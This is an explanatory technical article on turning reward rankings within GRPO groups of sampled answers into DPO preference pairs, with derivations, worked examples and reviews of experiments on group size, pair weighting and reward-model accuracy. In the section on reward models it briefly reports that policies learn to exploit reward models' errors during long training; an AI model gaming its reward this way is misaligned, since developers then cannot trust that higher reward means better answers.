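# Turning reward rankings within a group of sampled answers into preference pairs

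## Groups of sampled answers, their rewards, and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many current methods sample several answers to the same prompt and score each one. Two answers with different scores can then form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer treated as preferred and the other as rejected. These pairs are the usual input to preference optimisation, a family of training methods first developed to learn from human judgments of which answer is better.

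### Sampling and scoring a group

The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over answers for any prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning. The G rollouts for one prompt form a group. Because sampling is random, a group often contains both good and bad answers.

Group sizes vary. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question to train the mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 16 to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step for the reasoning model covered 32 questions, and therefore 512 answers.

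The rewards come from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks an answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a specified place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, the checker ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave a reward for keeping the reasoning inside specified tags, so even rule-based rewards can take more than two values.

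Programs cannot check the answers to most chatbot requests. For these requests, developers use a reward model, a network trained to take a prompt and an answer and return a numerical score meant to predict human preference. DeepSeek used reward models for general prompts but not for reasoning tasks, because it had found that policies learn to exploit the reward models' errors during long training runs.

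### The GRPO advantage

A reward of 1 means little on its own. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one it marks a rare success. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, therefore compares each rollout with the rest of its group. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

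The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages a rollout. It is positive for rollouts with rewards above the group mean and negative for those with rewards below it. The formula for $s$ divides by G, following *DemoPSD* (2026); software that divides by G − 1 gives advantages slightly smaller in magnitude. Implementations tend to add a tiny constant to the advantage's denominator so that it is never zero.

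In the basic version, every token (a word or word fragment) in a rollout receives the same advantage. The update multiplies that advantage by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping this ratio to a narrow range around 1 limits how much a single step can gain from changing the policy. A separate penalty discourages drift from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model.

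Proximal Policy Optimization, the earlier standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it does not need the second network. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit *DeepSeek-R1* with popularising the method, which developers of other open models then adopted. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) also describes it as widely adopted.

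If all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt's rewards contribute no gradient. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this happens most often when every rollout is wrong. Such a group also yields no preference pairs, because equal rewards don't rank the answers.

### From scores to preferences: the Bradley–Terry model

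The standard link between numerical scores and pairwise choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each item a score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

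Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To get the scores, developers usually collect comparisons from people and fit a reward model whose scores make those choices as likely as possible. They do this by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer people chose and $r_l$ is the score of the one they rejected.

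Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction. A reward model's score of 1.8 can therefore mean different things for different prompts. GRPO removes any such constant when it subtracts the group mean. *DeepSeekMath* describes this as a natural fit for reward models, which are typically trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

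Verifier rewards only put answers in order and do not have this probabilistic reading. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives a 73% chance that the correct answer beats the wrong one, but that figure only reflects the choice of 1 as the reward for being right. With a reward of 10, it would be almost 100%.

### The DPO loss

Preference training used to take two stages, first fitting a reward model to comparisons and then running reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy for a reward $r$ then has a known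 form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, and so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is an expression for the preference probability that contains only the policy and the reference policy. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let $d(y)$ be the difference between the log-probabilities that it and the reference policy give to an answer $y$:

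$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the log-probability margin is

$$m = d(y_w) - d(y_l).$$

The margin measures how much more the policy, relative to the reference policy, favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The DPO loss is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m).$$

When training starts from the reference policy, the margin is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose some steps later the preferred answer is about 20 times as likely as under the reference policy ($e^3$) and the rejected one about a seventh as likely ($e^{-2}$). The margin is then 3 + 2 = 5, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.47.

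Each step pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. That factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 at a margin of 5. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest push. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

The loss was originally used with labels from people, but it only requires a label for which answer is preferred. A reward can provide that label as well as a person can, provided the reward is sound. The same derivation works for whole rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from two items to a longer list.

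### Sorting a group into pairs: two examples

A group of G rollouts contains G(G − 1)/2 possible pairs, and each becomes a preference pair if its two rewards differ. Eight rollouts give at most 28 preference pairs, and sixteen give at most 120. A developer can keep all of them, only the pair of the best and worst answers, or some number in between. A pair's reward gap is the difference between its two rewards.

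Two invented groups of eight sampled answers show how much the preference pairs depend on the kind of reward. In example A, a verifier marked two answers correct and six wrong. In example B, a reward model scored the answers to an open-ended request.

| Rollout | Example A: reward | Example A: advantage | Example B: score | Example B: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
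| 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.29 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.2 | −0.48 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.58 | −3.0 | −2.28 |

In example A, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. The other 16 combinations are ties, one between the two correct answers and 15 among the wrong ones. Each correct answer appears in six pairs and each wrong one in two. With two-valued rewards, a group of eight gives at most 16 pairs, and only when exactly half the answers are correct.

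Example B has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 1.55. No two scores are equal, so all 28 combinations become pairs, but the strength of the preference varies greatly between them. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a person would prefer the first answer to the last more than 99% of the time, but would prefer the first to the second only about 55% of the time. The DPO loss receives both pairs in the same form, with one answer marked preferred and the other rejected.

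### A short history

Training on human rankings of several answers predates both GRPO and DPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed paid labellers four outputs per prompt and asked which was best. They asked for a choice because people had struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and offering four options spread the time spent reading each prompt over more outputs. About 5,000 choices were enough for simple style tasks, while their summarisation models used 60,000.

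In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one training item solved the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging within each prompt stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. This also matters for example B, whose 28 pairs come from only eight scores.

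In 2023 several groups used trained models to rank sampled answers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, sampled four answers per query, in most of their set-ups added two from an existing dataset, and scored them all with a reward model. Their loss penalised the policy for giving a lower-scoring answer a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-scoring one. A month later Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, sampled eight summaries of each document and used a ranking model trained on 64,000 human preferences to run a knockout tournament among them. Each of the tournament's seven matches gave one preference pair. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, drew 64 candidates per prompt and kept eight, chosen to resemble what an already optimised policy would write. A ranking model then labelled the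 pairs.

These methods were alternatives to reinforcement learning. GRPO has since become widespread, and every GRPO run produces scored groups as part of training. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, January 2026) proposed using the ranking inside each group during the run, by adding a DPO-style loss on the resulting pairs to the ordinary GRPO objective.

### What "free" means

Yari and Koto describe their pairs as "requiring no additional annotations". The rollouts and rewards already exist, so nobody has to read the answers and say which is better. Sorting eight rewards takes almost no computation, though the extra loss takes some.

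The rewards, though, require labels. A verifier for mathematics needs reference answers, and one for programming needs test cases. Yari and Koto trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with reference answers. They needed these answers to compute the correctness reward used for sorting.

The earlier human labeling is easier to see when the rewards come from a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the demonstrations and comparisons for InstructGPT. The reward-model dataset had 33,000 prompts with human rankings, and the reinforcement-learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Preference pairs built from that later stage would have needed no new labeling, but they would all have depended on the human rankings used to train the reward model.

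The earlier judgments can also come from a model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs and had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times with the answers in random order. It kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. This replaces most of the labelling cost with computing cost, but the reward model learns DeepSeek-V3's preferences, which may not match users'.

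Preference pairs derived from a verifier's rewards add no information about which answers are good beyond those rewards. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its formatting, that answer becomes the rejected one in a pair with every rollout in the group that the verifier accepted.

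## What preference pairs add to the rewards they come from

GRPO's update already includes a term for every comparison between two rollouts in a group. A pair loss such as DPO's changes the weights on these terms, which can make training better or worse. The usual argument for adding preference pairs to GRPO is that GRPO discards information that the pairs contain. Yari and Koto point out that a group of G rollouts offers on the order of G² comparisons, yet GRPO "collapses this rich signal into only O(G) scalar advantages". These counts are correct, but they don't show that the comparisons are missing from GRPO's update.

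### What a ranking keeps and loses

Anyone who has the rewards for a group can work out every comparison in it, but nobody can work out the rewards from the comparisons. The ranking therefore cannot contain more information about the answers than the rewards do. The advantages preserve the comparisons too, since

$$A_i - A_j = \frac{r_i - r_j}{s}.$$

This difference is positive exactly when rollout i has the higher reward.

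The comparisons in a group also overlap. If answer 1 beats answer 2 and answer 2 beats answer 3, comparing answer 1 with answer 3 adds no information. Eight answers without ties have 40,320 possible orders, so specifying one takes about 15 bits of information. The same eight answers form 28 pairs, which would carry 28 bits if the comparisons were unrelated. The overlap is greater with a verifier, because eight verdicts of correct or wrong carry at most 8 bits, however many pairs a developer builds from them.

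A ranking loses the size of the gaps between rewards. In example B, where a reward model scored eight answers from 2.1 down to −3.0, the top two answers are 0.2 apart and the bottom two are 2.8 apart, but each pair is one place apart in the ranking. If the last score were −0.3 instead of −3.0, the ranking would be the same, but every advantage in the group would change.

Ranking answers discards the size of the gaps between their scores, which can help when a reward model orders answers well but exaggerates some gaps. Any distortion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, while GRPO cancels only a constant added to all the scores or a factor that multiplies them all. When the gaps are meaningful, however, ranking discards information the policy could have learned from.

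### The GRPO gradient as a sum over pairs

Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO already works by comparing pairs. Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the gradient of rollout i's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that rollout more likely. They start with a simplified GRPO that has no clipping, no division by the standard deviation and no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. It compares each reward with $\bar r_{-i}$, the mean of the other G − 1 rewards:

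$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r_{-i})\, g_i.$$

The difference between one reward and the mean of the others equals the mean of its differences from each of them:

$$r_i - \bar r_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(r_i - r_j).$$

Putting this into the gradient gives a double sum in which every pair of rollouts appears twice, once as $(r_i - r_j)\,g_i$ and once as $(r_j - r_i)\,g_j$. These two terms add up to $(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$, and so

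$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

Each pair pushes the policy towards the better answer and away from the worse one in proportion to the reward gap, so ties contribute nothing. The G advantages are just a shorter way of writing the sum over all pairs.

The features left out of the simplified version mostly leave the pair structure intact. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, as GRPO does, only multiplies the sum by (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole group by one positive number:

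$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{G^2 s}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the resulting gradient at the policy that sampled the answers. The identity still holds if $g_i$ is the gradient of the average log-probability per token.

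Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every probability ratio is 1. In later updates on the same batch, GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio, and *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) writes clipping as a gate that either keeps or removes that gradient. The gate removes it once the ratio rises above the upper limit in a rollout with a positive advantage, or falls below the lower limit in a rollout with a negative advantage.

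The update is still a sum over pairs, but only unclipped tokens contribute to each $g_i$. One answer in a pair can therefore stop contributing before the other. If every token of the better answer has passed the upper limit, the pair only pushes the worse answer's probability down. The limit that applies to a rollout also depends on the group mean, so clipped pairs still depend partly on the rest of the group.

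### Why more pairs are not more evidence

An average over all pairs in a sample is an example of a U-statistic, a class of estimators that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. The theory of U-statistics explains why G² comparisons are not worth G² observations. Pairs that share a rollout also share whatever was lucky or unlucky about it. For one prompt, Zhou and colleagues find that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

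$$\frac{V}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right).$$

Here V/G is the error of an ideal estimator that subtracts the policy's true expected reward on the prompt instead of the group mean. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only halves the error. If the pairs were independent, the error would fall to about a quarter.

Zhou and colleagues measured these errors on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters in three set-ups of increasing ability. With eight rollouts per question, GRPO's error was close to that of the ideal estimator, and with 32 or 64 the two errors were nearly indistinguishable. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for large groups and under a technical assumption, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a lower error. So GRPO makes nearly full use of the rewards for estimating how to raise the average reward.

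The same analysis gives a best group size. Suppose each training step has a fixed budget of N rollouts, so that larger groups mean fewer prompts. The bound that Zhou and colleagues derive on how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable reward then depends on G through

$$\frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{N G}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } G^* = \sqrt{c_3 / c_1}.$$

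The constant $c_1$ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ the variance of the ideal estimator, and $c_3$ the extra error from small groups. Since N does not appear in $G^*$, the best group size should not depend on the budget.

Experiments only partly support this. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the word problems in GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per step, and a group size of 32 worked best at every checkpoint except the earliest. They repeated each run five times, and most differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best group size was 64 with budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts, but 128 with a budget of 4,096.

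The small differences in accuracy between group sizes are more informative than which sizes scored highest. With 4,096 rollouts per step, all six group sizes from 4 to 128 gave a test accuracy between 76.7% and 77.6%, even though the same number of rollouts yields about 42 times as many possible pairs in groups of 128 as in groups of 4.

### How DPO weights the same pairs

For a pair in which rollout i is preferred to rollout j, one step on the DPO loss moves the policy along

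$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_{ij})\,(g_i - g_j),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the pair's log-probability margin. The direction $g_i - g_j$ is the same as in GRPO. Only the weight is different. GRPO's weight is proportional to the reward gap, while DPO's depends on the margin.

In example B, the first and last answers have a reward gap of 5.1, and the first and second have a gap of 0.2. GRPO therefore gives the pair with the larger gap about 25 times the weight of the other pair. DPO gives the two pairs equal weight whenever their margins are equal.

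DPO's weight also shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two answers. With $\beta$ = 0.1, it is below 2% of its starting value at a margin of 50. In GRPO, two pairs from the same group with the same reward gap have equal weight until clipping stops the update, even if the policy has already separated one pair and not the other.

The best argument for a pair loss is that the margin contains information the rewards do not. But the margin comes from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the answers, and the ranking determines only its sign. The margin shows which comparisons the policy has yet to learn, but not whether they are right. If a verifier wrongly rejects a good answer, training on other prompts may make that answer more likely, which increases the weight on the mislabelled pair.

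Another drawback of a pair loss is that it may improve the ordering of answers without improving the average reward as fast as possible. At the policy that sampled the answers, the pair terms of the simplified GRPO average to the exact gradient of expected reward, but after reweighting by the margin they generally don't.

### The first step from the reference policy

When the policy still equals the reference policy, every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. The coefficient on a rollout's gradient is then the number of rollouts it beats minus the number that beat it, times that constant. If there are no ties, the rollout of rank k beats G − k others and loses to k − 1, which gives

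$$(G - k) - (k - 1) = G + 1 - 2k.$$

For eight rollouts the coefficients are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7.

Binary rewards produce many ties. If n of the G rollouts are correct, each correct one beats G − n others and each wrong one loses to n, so their coefficients are G − n and −n. Subtracting the group mean from the rewards gives the same numbers divided by G. In the first step, a pair loss over all pairs in a group therefore moves the policy in the same direction as GRPO. In example A, with two correct answers and six wrong ones, the pair coefficients are 6 and −2 and the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so both have a ratio of 3 to 1 in magnitude.

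Yari and Koto say that GRPO penalises wrong answers too weakly when few answers are correct, and that pairs strengthen the penalty because each poor answer is rejected in several pairs. But with binary rewards and one correct answer in eight, each wrong answer appears in only one pair. The coefficients are 7 for the correct answer and −1 for each wrong one, in the same proportion as GRPO's advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. Yari and Koto's own rewards were not binary, because they also scored formatting and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Wrong answers could therefore be rejected in favour of other wrong answers, but those extra comparisons came from the extra rewards.

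The first steps differ when the scores come from a reward model. The table compares them for example B, and its last column rescales the rank coefficients to have the same standard deviation as the advantages.

| Rollout | Score | GRPO advantage | Wins minus losses | Wins minus losses, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 5 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.65 |
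| 4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −1 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.29 | −3 | −0.65 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −0.48 | −5 | −1.09 |
| 8 | −3.0 | −2.28 | −7 | −1.53 |

GRPO puts most of its downward push on the lowest-ranked answer, whose pairs account for 55% of the total reward gap. The pair loss weights all 28 pairs equally, and only 7 of them (25%) include that answer. The pair loss also spreads out the top three answers, although their scores are nearly the same. It pushes rollout 5 down, whereas GRPO pushes it up, because rollout 5 scored above the mean but ranks in the bottom half.

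Which update is better depends on how accurate the reward model is. If the score of −3.0 reflects a serious fault, the large weight GRPO gives that answer is appropriate, but if the score is wrong, ranking reduces its effect on the update. Ranking also turns the 0.1 difference between the second and third answers into a full step, even though that difference may be noise.

An answer's wins minus its losses, divided by G − 1, is the share of the other rollouts it beats minus the share it loses to. The first step of the pair loss therefore raises the policy's chance of beating its own earlier answers, while GRPO raises the policy's average reward. These goals are the same when rewards are binary.

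The exact match with GRPO has two conditions, one of which is that both methods treat length the same way. The original DPO loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while the original GRPO averages over them, so a long answer counts for more in DPO. Yari and Koto remove this difference by using the average in their pair loss.

The match also lasts only while the margins are zero, which is true only at the start of a run with a frozen reference policy. If a developer reset the reference policy to the current policy before each batch, the first update on every batch would go in GRPO's direction, and the pair loss would change little except the step size.

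### Training with two rollouts per prompt

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested whether the number of pairs matters in itself by running GRPO with groups of two and groups of sixteen. If it does, training on one pair per prompt should do much worse than training on a large group. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 if one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Otherwise both are zero and the group contributes nothing.

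A group of two gives a very poor estimate of how hard a prompt is, but the errors average out. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a correct rollout has a wrong partner with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. A wrong rollout has a correct partner with probability p, so its average advantage is −p. A very large group would give the same values without division by the standard deviation.

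Wu and colleagues trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on 7,500 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on MATH only. Each run went through its problems 10 times. Every batch had 512 rollouts, with 16 for each of 32 prompts in the large-group runs and 2 for each of 256 prompts in the two-rollout runs. Because the two-rollout runs made fewer updates, they raised the learning rate for those runs from 0.000001 to 0.000008.

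Training with two rollouts per prompt reached 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. It used 12.5% of the rollouts, about 150,000 instead of 1.2 million, and 21% of the training time. A group of sixteen contains 120 possible pairs and a group of two contains one, so the two-rollout runs had less than 1% as many pairs to learn from. This is strong evidence against treating each pair as a separate unit of supervision, although the runs also differed in learning rate and number of prompts per batch.

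Some results were noticeably weaker:

- On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the distilled model solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with two rollouts, compared with 56.4% after training with sixteen. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems.
- On problems from the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the DAPO problems averaged 64.8% with two rollouts and 69.7% with sixteen. The smaller mathematics model fell behind by 4.4 points in the same test.

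The figure of 98.1% also makes two rollouts look better than they are, because it includes performance that the models had before training. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 42.2% with two rollouts and to 43.8% with sixteen, so the two-rollout run achieved about 85% of the sixteen-rollout run's improvement.

Small groups also waste rollouts on easy and hard prompts. If a policy is right 90% of the time, only 18% of groups of two contain both a correct and a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues added a version that samples again whenever the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. In longer training on MATH, this version outperformed groups of sixteen and took less time.

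These results apply to verifiable rewards, and Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work. The results don't automatically extend to those, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. For two scores, this is half the gap between them, so the advantages are always 1 and −1, whether the gap is 0.2 or 5.1. With a reward model, GRPO on groups of two therefore already uses only the ranking.

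Zhou and colleagues found that groups of 32 or more worked best, while Wu and colleagues had success with groups of two. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhou and colleagues held the number of rollouts fixed and tested no group smaller than four, whereas Wu and colleagues cut the number of rollouts by a factor of eight. In both experiments, large changes in the number of pairs made little difference to accuracy.

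### How GRPO weights prompts by difficulty

GRPO also weights whole prompts, and a pair loss can change these weights without anyone intending it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, analysed the weighting for binary rewards. They rewrote the GRPO objective, with clipping included, as the average difference between the score of a correct answer and that of a wrong one, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

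where p is the policy's chance of answering the prompt correctly. A correct answer's score is its average token ratio, with each ratio capped at the upper clipping limit. A wrong answer's score is the same average, but with the lower limit as a floor. The factor in front is largest when half the answers are correct and shrinks towards zero for very easy and very hard prompts.

Dr. GRPO, which omits division by the standard deviation, has the weight p(1 − p). This makes the imbalance larger relative to prompts of medium difficulty, although Li and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy. A prompt with a 10% success rate gets 60% of the maximum weight under GRPO and 36% under Dr. GRPO.

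In a pair loss, each prompt's weight depends on how the developer averages the pairs. A prompt with n correct answers out of G has n(G − n) correct–wrong pairs, so pooling all pairs in a batch, as Yari and Koto do, gives the same first-step weights as Dr. GRPO. Averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt the same weight. The table shows the weights for groups of eight, relative to a prompt with four correct answers.

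| Correct answers | GRPO | Dr. GRPO, or pairs pooled over the batch | Pairs averaged within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 44% | 100% |
| 2 | 87% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues tested GRPO with and without the factor on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without it, the share of training questions that the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it always got wrong fell further. Some of the benefit of a pair loss could therefore come from changing the prompt weights, which a developer can do in GRPO without building pairs.

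Their full method, DisCO, also removes clipping, limits how far each update can move the policy, and concentrates on the wrong answers that the policy is most likely to give. Li and colleagues explain the last change with a prompt that has one correct answer and 100 wrong ones. Suppose the policy scores the correct answer at 0.5, one wrong answer at 0.9 and the others at 0.001. It orders 99 of the 100 pairs correctly but still gives a wrong answer the highest score. The remaining pair matters more than the other 99, but the rewards alone are not enough to identify it, because all the wrong answers have a reward of zero.

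DisCO's best version averaged 53.3% over six mathematics benchmarks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 62.7% and GRPO averaged 59.2%. DisCO combines several changes, so these gains do not measure the contribution of the prompt weights alone.

The same experiments included TRPA, which applies the DPO loss to correct and wrong rollouts and adds a penalty on drift. It is closer to a test of DPO's pair weighting. TRPA averaged 47.0% with the smaller model, slightly better than GRPO, and 57.8% with the larger one, slightly worse than GRPO.

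### How far the equivalence with DPO extends

Several papers have turned the similarity between GRPO and DPO into a formal result. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives both as special cases of a common family of likelihoods over sampled answers. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove a more direct theorem for binary rewards and updates without clipping. In a group with m correct and n wrong rollouts, the GRPO gradient is

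$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{m+n}\;\cdot\;\text{average of } (g_i - g_j) \text{ over all correct–wrong pairs}.$$

The factor in front is again $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of correct rollouts. The DPO update averages the same differences with positive weights $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_{ij})$, so the two methods differ only in how they weight the pairs.

Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO keeps "the same optimization direction as GRPO", which goes further than the theorem. Two updates made from the same pair directions can point in different directions if their weights differ, just as equal parts north and east give a different heading from ten parts north and one part east. The updates are only sure to point the same way when the weights within each group are equal, as in the first step from the reference policy, and the relative weights of different prompts also match.

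Their own experiments show that the choice of method matters in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan searches and other tool use over several turns, and compared DPO on whole rollouts with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such tasks. DPO scored lower on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO on whole rollouts | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (search questions) | 58.4% | 61.6% | 69.6% |
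| 2Wiki (search questions) | 60.0% | 61.5% | 77.2% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 17.2% | 21.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 30.0% | 40.0% |

This is an imperfect test of the theorem. Truong and colleagues built one pair from the best and worst of four rollouts, and their ranking included small penalties for length and tool use. Their method overtook Flow-GRPO on all four benchmarks only after they added comparisons between individual steps and gave more weight to pairs the policy had not yet separated. The step comparisons match similar steps across two rollouts, which requires information that a ranking of final rewards does not contain.

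*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO does not belong with GRPO. It says that DPO no longer maximises expected reward directly and gives up exploration, because it learns from existing pairs and not from new samples. The point about exploration is right for DPO on a fixed dataset, but not for pairs built from each new group during a GRPO run, where the policy keeps sampling. The point about the objective still applies, because weights based on the margin change what the update optimises.

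## Checking that a reward ranking can be trusted

If a reward ranks two answers wrongly, the preference pair made from them is wrong too. Because a pair loss does not depend on the size of the reward gap, a tiny, accidental difference counts as much as a clear one. Training on pairs therefore relies on five assumptions: the reward orders answers to the same prompt correctly, the gaps are large compared with scoring noise, the order reflects the quality the developer wants, a single number can order the answers at all, and the first four stay true as the policy changes. A developer can test all of them, often with little or no new labelling.

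### Reward models on answers from one policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. Those comparisons often involve answers from several models. The answers in a group all come from one policy and tend to be more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured the difference by training five reward models on different mixtures of answers, then testing them on pairs from one policy with 2.8 billion parameters and on pairs from other models. A stronger reward model, used in place of human judges, supplied the correct order.

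| Share of training prompts with answers from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 59% | 76% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers, at 59%, which is not much better than chance. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can rank a group of sampled answers, and the test has to use pairs of the policy's own answers.

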